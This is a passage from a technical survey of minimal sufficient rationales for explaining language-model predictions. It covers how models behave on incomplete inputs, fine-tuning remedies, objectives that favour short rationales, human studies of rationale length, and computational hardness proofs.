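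They therefore changed the sampling. Half of the time, they gave the model the full context. Otherwise, they drew a size uniformly from 1 to the sequence length, then a random subset of that size. With 1,024 tokens, the new scheme produces a subset of fewer than ten about once in 230 draws. For a translation model, they instead dropped each token with probability $1 - 1/T$ in a text of $T$ tokens, so that one token survives on average.

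Vafa and colleagues tested this kind of training on the majority language, where the correct probabilities are known. They trained one small transformer on complete texts and another on texts with each token dropped with probability one half. The texts have only 19 tokens, so this produces fragments of every size often enough. On complete texts, both models had a perplexity of 1.8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On fragments, the first model was too confident about the majority after only a few bits, while the second gave probabilities close to the correct ones. Such overconfidence makes rationales too short under a probability threshold.

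Fine-tuning was enough for GPT-2. Vafa and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version for 15 hours on one GPU, using an open recreation of its original training data. The repetition of "the" disappeared, and their greedy search then found rationales about half as long. Perplexity on complete texts fell from 18.3 to 17.1, which they believe happened because the test set was more like the fine-tuning data than like GPT-2's original data, not because of the incomplete texts. This similarity could also have hidden a small loss caused by training on incomplete texts, which a comparison with a second GPT-2 fine-tuned only on complete texts would have revealed. The translation model gives a cleaner comparison because it was trained and fine-tuned on the same dataset. Its translation score was 34.8 both before and after fine-tuning.

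Hase and colleagues independently developed nearly the same remedy for classifiers, which they call counterfactual training. Each text appears twice in its training batch with the same label, once complete and once with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed.

They first compared the five methods in the table on ordinary models. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each on two tasks: classifying the logical relation between two sentences (SNLI) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They reasoned that a method that lowers accuracy less produces inputs more familiar to the model. Attention masking and mask tokens lowered accuracy least. Accuracy with zero vectors was up to 10.45 points lower than with mask tokens, and accuracy with deletion was up to 4.72 points lower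 than with attention masking.

Sampling replacements, the method closest to the exact calculation, regularly scored more than ten points below the best method. This may be partly an artefact, because sampling was so slow that Hase and colleagues used only one random removal per text, whereas for the other methods they took a majority vote over ten. The number of sampled replacements probably wasn't the problem, since they chose ten per text after finding that 25, 50 and 100 did no better.

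Counterfactual training raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between methods. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by about 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets.

Counterfactual training also changed which subsets looked sufficient. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues searched at random for subsets that kept the model's confidence high. In ordinary models, the best subsets gave the original prediction 1.5 points more confidence than the full text did. In counterfactually trained models, they gave it 15.4 points less than the full text did. Parallel Local Search, the group's own search method, produced the same gap. So on this task, much of the apparent sufficiency came from how ordinary models behave on fragments. The other datasets showed no comparable change.

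For GPT-2, training on fragments had the opposite effect and made sufficient subsets easier to find. The number of possible answers probably explains the difference. SNLI has three classes, so an arbitrary but confident output is often right by luck, whereas an arbitrary output from GPT-2 has to match one token out of 50,257.

Bassan and colleagues object that random removal doesn't settle which features to remove or how many, and that it may remove critical words and damage the model. They train a network with a second output that selects a subset, then run the network again on that subset. The training loss rewards making the same prediction the second time and penalises large subsets. The network thus trains on the subsets it will later output as explanations. Hase and colleagues considered a similar approach, but running a full search for every training example could have required up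 to a thousand times as many runs of the model. Because Bassan and colleagues' network selects the subset after processing the full text, it could learn to signal its prediction through the choice of positions rather than through the words in them.

### Explaining a different model

A rationale from a fine-tuned GPT-2 is about a network with different weights, so it may not explain why the original GPT-2 predicted "constitutionality". The two models may predict the same token from the full context but depend on different words. Hase and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal to train a separate model solely for evaluating explanations.

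Their answer is to use the retrained model for the task as well, so that the model being explained is the one in use. They also warn against preferring an ordinary model because it scores better on tests of explanations, since those scores partly reflect its accidental behaviour on fragments. This is reasonable advice for a developer who hasn't yet released a model, but it doesn't help explain a prediction that an existing model has already made.

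The exact calculation averages over GPT-2's own predictions, including its mistakes. Fine-tuning on real text instead trains the model towards the true probabilities, so it may correct a mistake that the explanation was supposed to reveal.

Sridhar and colleagues partly avoid both problems by leaving the original model unchanged and adding a small correction to its output. If the model's scores for $m$ classes are $z$, the corrected scores are $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on an incomplete input matches the original model's prediction on the complete input, whether or not that prediction is right. They tested the method on eight medical datasets, including exam questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with omitted words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". The method often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did.

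That makes the correction attractive for multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't transfer easily to next-token prediction. The correction has $m^2 + m$ parameters for $m$ options, so four answer options need 20. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would need more than 16 billion, twice as many as the model has. For such cases, Sridhar and colleagues suggest a restricted version that only rescales and shifts each score separately. But if a fragment's scores have lost the information needed to tell two continuations apart, no correction can restore it.

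### Llama and Mistral on partial prompts

Chat models are much larger than GPT-2 and get further training to follow instructions, but most still learn to predict the next token from complete contexts. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares importance scores by running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on partial inputs. Each token keeps its embedding with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise the embedding becomes zero.

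In an earlier version of this test, methods that gave higher scores overall had an advantage because they kept more tokens. On one set of film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while one of the sparser methods kept 8. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the tokens. They then measure how far the next-token distribution moves from the original, relative to how far it moves when every embedding is set to zero.

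The importance scores preserved the output better than random scores only when more than half of the input remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the scores misrank the top tokens. Zeroed embeddings may also disrupt the models so much that choosing good tokens makes little difference. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered inputs may not resemble natural text.

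The result on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, looks particularly odd. On the same relative scale, where 1 is the shift from zeroing everything, removing high-scoring tokens had an effect of 1.6 to 2.4 on the smaller Llama model, depending on the scoring method. Even random scores gave 1.9. If leaving out tokens only took away information, most partial inputs should fall between the full input and the empty one.

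Other explanations are possible. A fragment can be misleading, and the ratio is also large when the all-zero input happens to produce nearly the original answer. Mistral scored only .40 to .50 on the same questions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored .46 to .53, so this isn't a general feature of chat models. When Huang and Chan reused the attention weights from the full input, the smaller Llama's scores fell to between .57 and .70, which suggests that much of the excess came from shifts in attention on partly zeroed inputs. But fixed attention weights are unsuitable for testing sufficiency because they were computed from the full text and still carry information about the omitted words.

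Chat models also need input tokens that nobody would count as evidence, such as the template markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Huang and Chan had to add the marker for the assistant's turn to Llama's input to get answers in the right format, though Mistral didn't need it. *Tracing the Evidence* keeps template tokens in place throughout its tests. Hase and colleagues likewise never removed the question when a task paired a question with a document. A rationale found under such rules is sufficient only together with the tokens that are never removed.

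### Models trained with gaps from the start

Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in a row of mask tokens, so they have to work with incomplete texts. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) describes the usual training, which draws a masking ratio uniformly between 0 and 1, masks each token independently with that probability, and trains the model to predict the masked tokens. This makes every number of kept tokens equally likely, much like Vafa and colleagues' repaired sampling. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) matches that sampling even more closely when it estimates the probability of a response, because it first draws the number of tokens to mask and then a random subset of that size.

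These models are trained directly for compatibility. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) shows that the loss corresponds to the average divergence between the model's predictions and the true conditional probabilities given the unmasked tokens. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) points out that a trained model only approximates those probabilities.

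Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use this property for explanation. They consider an explanation faithful only if the model's training covered the kind of altered input the explanation relies on, a condition they call validity. By that standard, explanations that remove words from an ordinary model's input are invalid because they reflect extrapolation. Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to handle mask tokens throughout pretraining, so the objection to using a separate fine-tuned version does not apply. On average, it scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

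## Brevity: smallest, irreducible and penalised rationales

Researchers use "minimal" for three different properties of a sufficient subset. A minimum rationale has the fewest tokens of all sufficient subsets. A subset-minimal rationale contains no smaller sufficient subset. A rationale is irreducible if dropping any single token makes it insufficient, even if dropping several at once would not. Every minimum rationale is subset-minimal and every subset-minimal rationale is irreducible, but neither statement holds in reverse.

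In the four-token example, {1,3,4} is subset-minimal because it gives the target a probability of .70, while no proper subset of it gives more than .45. It isn't a minimum rationale, because the two tokens {1,2} are also sufficient. Someone shown only {1,3,4} could check that every token is needed and wrongly conclude that the prediction takes three. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), in which language models look for sufficient reasons by querying a checker, defines the surplus as the number of tokens beyond the smallest sufficient size, which is one here. One method tested in that paper always returned a subset-minimal answer but still had a positive surplus.

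Negation shows how a rationale can be irreducible without being subset-minimal. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "Nobody denies it's good" and predicts a positive review from "good" alone. Adding either "nobody" or "denies" makes the prediction negative, but adding both makes it positive again because the two negatives cancel. "Nobody" and "denies" without "good" don't give a positive prediction either. So {good} and {nobody, denies, good} are sufficient, but no pair of these tokens is. The three-token set is irreducible because removing any single token makes it insufficient, but it isn't subset-minimal because it contains {good}.

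The names vary between papers. The "minimal core" of Chowdhury and Manocha is the smallest subset, while the "minimal sufficient reason" in *Procedure without Judgment* is only subset-minimal. *DD-CAM* (2026), which explains image classifiers, uses "1-minimal" for irreducible. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use the less ambiguous terms "cardinally-minimal" for the smallest and "subset-minimal" for the weaker property.

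### When an extra token undoes sufficiency

Irreducible and subset-minimal rationales differ only when the sufficiency criterion is not monotone, meaning that adding a token can make a sufficient subset insufficient. In the four-token example, adding token 3 to {1,2} does this.

Under a monotone criterion, the two notions coincide. If an irreducible set $S$ contained a smaller sufficient set $T$, removing any token in $S$ but not in $T$ would leave a set that still contains $T$. That set would be sufficient by monotonicity, so $S$ would not be irreducible.

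Robust sufficiency is monotone, because each additional kept token leaves fewer replacements that could change the prediction. An irreducible rationale can still be larger than necessary. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy network with three inputs, each 0 or 1. When all three are 1, fixing the third input guarantees the output. Fixing the first two together also guarantees it, but fixing either one alone does not, so those two inputs form an irreducible explanation of size two even though the minimum size is one.

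*Unifying Formal Explanations* points out that probabilistic sufficiency is monotone only in the strict case, where every replacement must preserve the prediction. In other cases, subset-minimality is laborious to confirm. Checking that a ten-token rationale is irreducible takes ten tests, one for removing each token, but checking that it is subset-minimal can take 1,023, one for each proper subset. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) therefore settle for irreducible explanations, which they call locally minimal. They cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the explanations found this way were subset-minimal.

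That figure may not carry over to language models, which are very different from decision trees. But the shortcut is exact for at least one class of models. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) proves that if a model adds up a fixed contribution from each feature, and the replacements are drawn independently, every irreducible explanation is subset-minimal. The majority language is an example. Adding an observed 0 to a sufficient set of 1s can make it insufficient, but a 0 always counts against a majority of ones, so a search can remove it without removing anything else at the same time. A fixed contribution cannot represent the effect of "nobody" in "Nobody denies it's good", because that effect depends on whether "denies" is present.

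### Constraint, budget or penalty

Vafa and colleagues require sufficiency and then minimise length. Other methods fix the length and maximise the model's confidence, or combine length and confidence in a single score. With $x_S$ for the kept tokens and $y$ for the target, the three problems are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{constraint:}\quad & \min_S |S| \ \text{ subject to } S \text{ being sufficient},\\
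\text{budget:}\quad & \max_S \, p(y \mid x_S) \ \text{ subject to } |S| \leq B,\\
\text{penalty:}\quad & \min_S \ \lambda |S| - \log p(y \mid x_S).
\end{aligned}$$

They give different answers in the four-token example, where a subset is sufficient if the target's probability exceeds .5.

| Problem | Setting | Solution | Target's probability | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | above .5 | {1,2} or {2,4} | .60 or .52 | yes |
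| Budget | one token | {3} | .40 | no |
| Budget | two tokens | {1,2} | .60 | yes |
| Budget | three tokens | {1,3,4} | .70 | yes |
| Penalty | λ below .203 | {1,2,3,4} | .90 | yes |
| Penalty | λ from .203 to .405 | {1,2} | .60 | yes |
| Penalty | λ from .405 to 1.386 | {3} | .40 | no |
| Penalty | λ above 1.386 | none | .10 | no |

A budget is simple to apply, but someone has to choose its length. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, used the average length of human highlights, rounded to the nearest ten percent of the text, or 20% where a dataset had no highlights. The budget was 30% for film reviews and 10% for abstracts of medical trials. Individual texts may need much less. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) treats the same percentages as upper limits and chooses a length for each text. On the two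 datasets with long texts, the vast majority of rationales stayed below the limit, and in one setting they were about 20 tokens shorter on average. On short texts, the difference was about one token.

Raising the budget one token at a time, and testing only the subset that gives the target the highest probability, would find the minimum size under a probability threshold. Under the top-token rule, this search can overshoot. Suppose the pair of tokens with the highest target probability gives the target .45 and a rival .50, while another pair gives the target .30 and no other token more than .10. The search would test only the first pair, which fails because the rival is more probable, and move on to three tokens even though the second pair is sufficient.

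In the penalised problem, λ sets how much log-probability a token must contribute to be kept. The objective is 4λ + .105 for all four tokens, since −log .90 is .105, and 2λ + .511 for {1,2}, so {1,2} is better than the full set once λ exceeds .203. Token 3 alone gives λ + .916, which is the lowest value when λ is between .405 and 1.386. Above 1.386 the empty set is optimal, with a value of 2.303 for every λ. The penalised problem therefore returns an insufficient token over a wide range of λ, because its objective trades sufficiency against size.

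The penalised objective can also fail to yield the minimum rationale, whatever the value of λ. If the threshold were .68 instead of .5, the minimum rationale would be {1,3,4}. Searching with a budget of three tokens would find it, but no value of λ would select it, because whenever {1,3,4} scores better than the full set, {1,2} scores better still.

Vafa and colleagues chose a hard constraint partly because penalised methods sometimes return empty rationales. Jain and colleagues found that the generator and encoder of Lei and colleagues, and a later system by Bastings and others, tended to select either the whole text or nothing. They tried twenty penalty settings for the first system on each dataset, and many produced one of these two results. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) describes this all-or-nothing selection as a known weakness of such systems.

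As the table shows, both extremes are correct solutions to the penalised problem for some λ, and a single λ usually has to serve a whole dataset. In the four-token example, λ = .15 keeps everything. If the target's probability also rises from .10 to .90 in a longer text, but the log-probability rises evenly over twenty tokens, each token contributes only .11 and the same λ keeps nothing. Jain and colleagues also report that training these systems is unstable, with results that vary from one random seed to another, so the objective is probably not the only cause of the collapse.

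One fix is to penalise length only above a target. Jain and colleagues use $\max(0, |S|/L - d)$ for a text of $L$ tokens, so shortening a rationale below the share $d$ doesn't reduce the penalty further. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) penalises any distance from the target share, so rationales that are too short are penalised too. These penalties discourage empty rationales, but they are only a soft budget and still don't require the prediction to stay the same.

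### Why the best selector is deterministic

Systems that learn to produce rationales often have a selector that assigns a probability to each subset and draws one at random. Vafa and colleagues prove that, under the penalised objective, the best selector needs no randomness. Let

$$g(x, y, S) = \log p(y \mid x_S) - \lambda |S| ,$$

which is the penalised cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better. A selector $q(S \mid x, y)$ should maximise the average of $g$ over texts and over the subsets it draws. For any one text,

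$$\mathbb{E}_{S \sim q}\,[g(x, y, S)] \;\leq\; \max_S \, g(x, y, S) ,$$

because an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. A selector that always picks a subset with the highest $g$ reaches this bound on every text, so no other selector has a higher average.

In the four-token example with λ = .3, {1,2} scores −1.11 and {3} scores −1.22. Choosing between them by a coin toss would average −1.16, which is worse than always choosing {1,2}. The two tie when λ is log 1.5, or about .405, and a random choice then does equally well. The theorem guarantees that some deterministic selector is optimal, and a random selector can match it only by mixing subsets that tie for the best score.

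The result reduces the training objective to a separate search over subsets for each text, the same kind of problem that Vafa and colleagues pose. It holds for any fixed predictive model $p$, but many systems train the selector and the predictor together, and joint training can converge on the wrong deterministic choice.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a text of two sentences, of which the selector may keep one. Suppose the selector starts by always choosing the less informative sentence. The predictor learns to use that sentence and has a loss of, say, 2. If the selector switched to the better sentence, the loss would jump to 10, because the predictor has not been trained on it. The selector therefore keeps choosing the worse sentence, even though the loss would be only 1 if the selector and predictor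 both switched to the better one.

Yu and colleagues prove that this is a general feature of the objective. With the predictor fixed, the expected loss is linear in the selection probabilities. With the best predictor for each selector, the loss is the minimum of many such linear functions, so it is concave. Its low points are at the ends, where the selector is deterministic, and training can stop at the end with the higher loss. Searching over subsets of a fixed model's input avoids this problem because the predictor doesn't change during the search.

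### Tokens, words, sentences and costs

Which rationale is smallest also depends on the unit counted. Suppose a rare surname of three tokens and a pair of common one-token words are each sufficient. The pair is smaller in tokens, but the surname is smaller in words. A token-level rationale can also include only part of a word. Vafa and colleagues minimise the number of tokens, but people annotate whole words, so for GPT-2 they split the annotators' words into tokens before comparing the human and model rationales. For translation, they instead merged the rationales for the pieces of each word.

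Rationales built from larger units, such as sentences, are easier to read but include unhelpful words. The choice of unit can also change which rationale is smallest. Four tokens drawn from four sentences are a smaller rationale than one thirty-token sentence if size is counted in tokens, but a larger one if it is counted in sentences.

La Malfa and colleagues replace the count with a total cost, $\sum_{w \in E} \mathcal{C}(w)$, in which each word $w$ of the explanation $E$ has its own positive cost $\mathcal{C}(w)$. With unequal costs, one can test whether a prediction depends on words that ought to be irrelevant, such as the names of actors in a film review. If each name costs more than all the other words combined, the lowest-cost explanation includes a name only when every robust explanation does. La Malfa and colleagues found such cases, including a review that begins by naming Salma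 Hayek and the director Julie Taymor.

They also use the method to repair explanations from other tools. If a set of words from Anchors is not robust, they keep those words and look for the fewest additional ones that make the set robust. The result is the smallest robust extension of that set, but it may be larger than the smallest robust explanation overall.

A penalty can also depend on how the selected tokens are arranged. Lei and colleagues penalise scattered selections by counting the switches between kept and omitted tokens. In the middle of a text, a four-word phrase has two switches and four separate words have eight, although a plain count gives the same length for both.

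### Whether shorter rationales are easier to understand

Vafa and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that shorter rationales are easier to interpret, and Bassan, Elboher and colleagues describe a preference for smaller subsets as the prevailing consensus. La Malfa and colleagues add a reason that doesn't depend on the reader, which is that removing conditions from an explanation never reduces the number of inputs it applies to. This is a good reason to remove redundant tokens, but it doesn't favour {1,2} over {1,3,4}, because neither set contains the other and the two-token combination could be rarer. The argument therefore supports subset-minimal rationales more than minimum ones.

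In several user studies, people preferred short explanations or performed better with them, though none of these studies involved language models. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, cites a 2018 study by Narayanan and others in which 100 participants responded more slowly to larger explanations and were less satisfied with them. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared justifications for a meeting schedule that cited two, three or four people's preferences. They favoured the shorter justification, and more strongly when the lengths differed by two preferences instead of one. For image classifiers, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and others in which people were most accurate when each explanation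 had no more than eight concepts.

Words taken out of a sentence often don't make sense individually, unlike the preferences and visual concepts in the scheduling and image studies. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested text rationales on people. They trained a model, LimitedInk, to select a set percentage of a film review, and showed participants only the selected words from 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly. Participants guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. Each person saw a given review at only one length, so nobody could piece it together from several versions. The study had 110 participants, who completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

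When shown the 10% of words that the model selected, people were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly selected words. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference at this length, but their test compares people's average answer, positive or negative, rather than their accuracy. The safer reading is that the shortest rationales were no better than random words. The model's longer selections did help, and the improvement levelled off at around 40% of the text. Earlier systems had typically selected 10–30% of the text on the same dataset.

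LimitedInk chose these rationales to fill a budget. The test reviews average about 800 tokens by Jain and colleagues' count, so a 10% rationale could be as many as 80 tokens, and it wasn't a minimum rationale in Vafa and colleagues' sense. The study also covers only one dataset and one system. Still, it is direct evidence against assuming that the shortest selection is the clearest, because the model classified these reviews correctly and people shown 10% of the words often could not.

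Jain and colleagues kept the length of rationales constant and varied whether the words were in one unbroken passage or scattered. Three people judged each rationale from 100 texts per dataset. For film reviews, they identified the sentiment 84% of the time from a random unbroken passage and 65% of the time from the same number of scattered random words. They rated the unbroken passages 3.80 out of 5 for readability and the scattered words 2.07. But on questions about short passages, people answered 66% correctly using scattered words from Lei and colleagues' system and 57% using unbroken selections, even though they found the scattered words much harder to read.

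Both studies hid the rest of the text. Neither tested highlighting a minimum rationale within the full passage. Readers could then see the surrounding words too, so the context left out of the rationale would matter less for understanding it.

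## Why the exact problem is hard to compute

Finding a minimum rationale is hard because there are so many subsets to check and because checking even one can be hard. The fine-tuning that Vafa and colleagues use reduces each check to one run of the model, but it doesn't reduce the number of subsets.

If a search may keep or drop each of 50 tokens in a context, there are about $10^{15}$ possible subsets. Someone who knew that six tokens were enough could skip the larger subsets, but 18,260,636 would remain. A greedy search that adds one token at a time and stops at six tokens tests only 50 + 49 + 48 + 47 + 46 + 45 = 285 subsets. At a thousand subsets per second, the greedy search takes less than a third of a second, testing every subset of up to six tokens takes about five hours, and testing all the subsets takes more than 35,000 years.

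Results from complexity theory make it very unlikely that any algorithm can quickly find the smallest rationale for neural networks in general. The slowness of brute force doesn't prove this, because some problems can be solved without checking every candidate. A navigation app, for example, finds the shortest route without listing every route.

### NP and harder classes

Complexity theorists usually turn an optimisation problem into a yes-or-no question. Here the question is whether any subset of at most $k$ tokens is sufficient. They consider an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

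NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an efficient algorithm can confirm a "yes" when given a proposed solution. With baseline sufficiency, the rationale question is in NP, because one run of the model can confirm that a proposed subset works. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and an efficient algorithm for any one of them would yield efficient algorithms for all of NP. Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems but need not be in NP.

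Robust sufficiency is harder to confirm because the prediction must stay the same under every permitted replacement. Deciding whether any subset meets this condition is a problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ. It would be in NP if an oracle, an imaginary device that answers instantly, could check the condition for each subset. The class NP^PP has a different oracle, which answers questions about proportions, such as whether more than half of the possible replacements preserve the prediction. Researchers widely believe that both classes contain problems harder than any in NP.

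Bassan and colleagues place the three kinds of sufficiency in these classes. Their theorems are about networks of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In the table, $n$ is the number of input features and ε can be any positive number, however small.

| Sufficiency | Finding a minimum rationale | Approximating its size |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | NP-hard within a factor of $n^{1-ε}$ |
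| Robust | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard within a factor of $n^{1/2-ε}$ |
| Probabilistic | NP^PP-hard | NP-hard within a factor of $n^{1-ε}$ |

Earlier proofs for robust sufficiency covered only inputs of 0 or 1. With continuous inputs, a replacement that changes the prediction might involve numbers too long to write down. Bassan and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying which ReLU units are active instead of specifying the input values. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods can efficiently find a suitable replacement or show that there is none.

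### Turning a logic puzzle into a rationale

Researchers usually prove that a problem is hard by reduction, which translates every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. For baseline sufficiency, Bassan and colleagues start from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values to the variables $x_1, \dots, x_m$ of a logical formula φ makes φ true.

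If φ is true when every variable is true, the question is already answered. Otherwise, they form

$$\varphi' = \varphi \lor (x_1 \land x_2 \land \dots \land x_m),$$

which is true if φ is true or if every variable is true. They then build a ReLU network that computes φ′, with 1 for true and 0 for false. This is always possible with a network of reasonable size, because ReLU units can act as logic gates. For example, $\max(0, 1 - x)$ computes "not $x$", and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$".

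The input to explain consists entirely of ones, so the network outputs 1. Omitted features are replaced with 0, so keeping a subset of the features sets those variables to true and the rest to false. When at least one feature is missing, the second part of φ′ is false, so the network outputs 1 only if φ is true. Therefore, a sufficient subset of at most $m-1$ features exists exactly when φ can be satisfied.

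For instance, if φ means "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is true", then {1} and {2} are both sufficient. If φ is the contradiction "$x_1$ is true and $x_1$ is false", only the full set {1,2} is sufficient. An efficient algorithm for finding minimum rationales would distinguish satisfiable formulas from contradictions, and so would solve satisfiability efficiently.

A small change to the construction shows that approximation is hard too. Add $d$ extra inputs that φ ignores, and require all of them to be 1 in the second part of φ′. If φ can be satisfied, the smallest rationale has at most $m-1$ features, and otherwise it has all $m+d$. With $m = 10$ and $d = 990$, the minimum is either at most 9 or exactly 1,000. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 would return at most 900 features in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so we could tell from its output whether φ can be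 satisfied. Making $d$ a larger power of $m$ rules out a factor of $n^{1-ε}$ for any ε. Returning the whole input is within a factor of $n$ of any nonempty minimum, so in the worst case an efficient algorithm can guarantee hardly anything better.

Bassan and colleagues' proof of this bound for baseline sufficiency has a gap. It starts from the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, meaning the largest set of points that are all linked to one another. The minimum rationale then corresponds to the points outside that clique. But a simple algorithm can always find a set of points, at most twice the minimum size, whose removal leaves a clique, so these instances are easy to approximate even though the largest clique is not. The padded formula establishes the bound without using cliques.

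### Easier models

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) helps show how much of the difficulty comes from the network by comparing three classes of models with inputs of 0 or 1. It requires the prediction to stay the same under every replacement. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is a flow chart of questions about single features in which no path asks about the same feature twice. Decision trees are a special case of these diagrams. A multilayer perceptron is a feed-forward neural network, here with ReLU units.

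| Model | Finding a minimum rationale | Checking one subset | Counting the inputs that give a certain output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Free binary decision diagram | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Multilayer perceptron | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in coNP if an efficient algorithm can check a proof that the answer is "no", rather than "yes" as in NP. Here, a single replacement that changes the prediction is such a proof. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, and these counts matter for probabilistic sufficiency.

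For decision diagrams, checking whether a subset is sufficient is easy, but finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete, even for decision trees. For multilayer perceptrons, both tasks are hard, even with a small, fixed number of layers.

For a perceptron, sorting the features by how much they support the prediction solves the problem. Each feature's support is fixed, so the $k$ most supportive features are sufficient if any $k$ features are. The majority language is an example. Importance scores give an exact solution here because the features don't interact, unlike the tokens in the four-token example.

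### When a subset-minimal rationale is easier

A subset-minimal rationale is one that contains no smaller sufficient subset. If the criterion is monotone, one pass through the tokens finds such a rationale. The pass removes each token in turn and puts it back if the remaining tokens are no longer sufficient, so it takes only $n$ checks. For a decision tree under robust sufficiency, each check is efficient, so the whole procedure is too. For a neural network, the procedure still works, but each check is a coNP-complete problem, as Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) also point out in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*.

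Baseline sufficiency has the opposite problem, because each check takes little compute but the criterion isn't monotone. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that finding a subset-minimal rationale under this criterion is NP-hard for neural networks, even with a single fixed filler. The proof uses the same formula φ′. If φ is unsatisfiable, the full input is the only sufficient subset and is therefore subset-minimal. If φ is satisfiable, some smaller subset is sufficient, so every subset-minimal rationale omits part of the input. Finding an irreducible rationale is still easy. For 50 tokens, repeatedly removing any token that the prediction doesn't need takes at most 1,275 runs.

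*Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a proof by Marcelo Arenas and others that, with random replacements, finding a subset-minimal rationale is NP-hard even for a decision tree. The same problem can be solved efficiently when every replacement has to preserve the prediction.

The paper's positive results are about global explanations. A global explanation is one set of features used for a whole dataset and judged by its average success. Averaging makes the criterion monotone. If the replacements come from a finite dataset, one can efficiently find a subset-minimal global explanation for any model that runs efficiently. Global explanations are useful for a table in which column three is always income. They are much less useful for text, where the third token may be "Court" in one passage and a comma in the next, and they don't explain individual predictions.

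### Why the set-cover guarantee does not apply

Vafa and colleagues motivate their greedy search by comparing it to set cover. Set cover is the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection, such as the fewest radio masts that together reach every town. The greedy method repeatedly chooses the mast that reaches the most towns not yet covered. Vašek Chvátal proved in 1979 that this method never uses more than $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1d$ times the minimum number of masts, where $d$ is the largest number of towns any one mast reaches. For $d = 100$, this factor is about 5.2.

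Set cover is actually a special case of the rationale problem. A network can treat each token as a mast and predict the target only if the kept tokens reach every town. But a guarantee for a special case need not hold in general, and this one depends on diminishing returns. A mast adds fewer new towns, or at best the same number, once other masts are in place. In symbols, for a value function $v$, any sets $S \subseteq S'$ and any item $i$ outside $S'$,

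$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\geq\; v(S' \cup \{i\}) - v(S').$$

A function with this property is called submodular. In 1982, Laurence Wolsey extended the greedy guarantee to all submodular functions that never decrease when an item is added.

The probability of a target token doesn't have to satisfy either condition. In the four-token example, token 1 raises the probability by .10 on its own but by .35 when token 2 is present, so its return increases. Adding token 3 to {1,2} lowers the probability. The two negatives in "Nobody denies it's good" interact in a similar way.

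*Unifying Formal Explanations* gives an example with three random bits and the rule $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land x_3$. The input is (1, 1, 1), and $v$ is the probability that the output stays 1 when the omitted bits are random. Keeping $x_1$ raises $v$ by 1/8 if nothing else is kept, by 0 if $x_2$ is also kept, and by 1/4 if $x_3$ is also kept. The gain from keeping a bit therefore neither consistently shrinks nor consistently grows as other bits are kept.

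Without diminishing returns, greedy search can return a rationale much larger than necessary. Suppose the target starts with a probability of .10 and the context has 50 tokens. Two of them raise the probability to .9 together but have no effect separately, and each of the other 48 adds .008. If sufficiency requires more than .5, greedy search adds all 48 weak tokens first, reaches only .484, and then has to add the pair as well, so it returns 50 tokens when two would have been enough. Vafa and colleagues' greedy rationales were much closer to the minimum size, at 1.2 times it on average in 40 test cases, but the set-cover theorem doesn't explain that success.

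### Typical prompts and transformers

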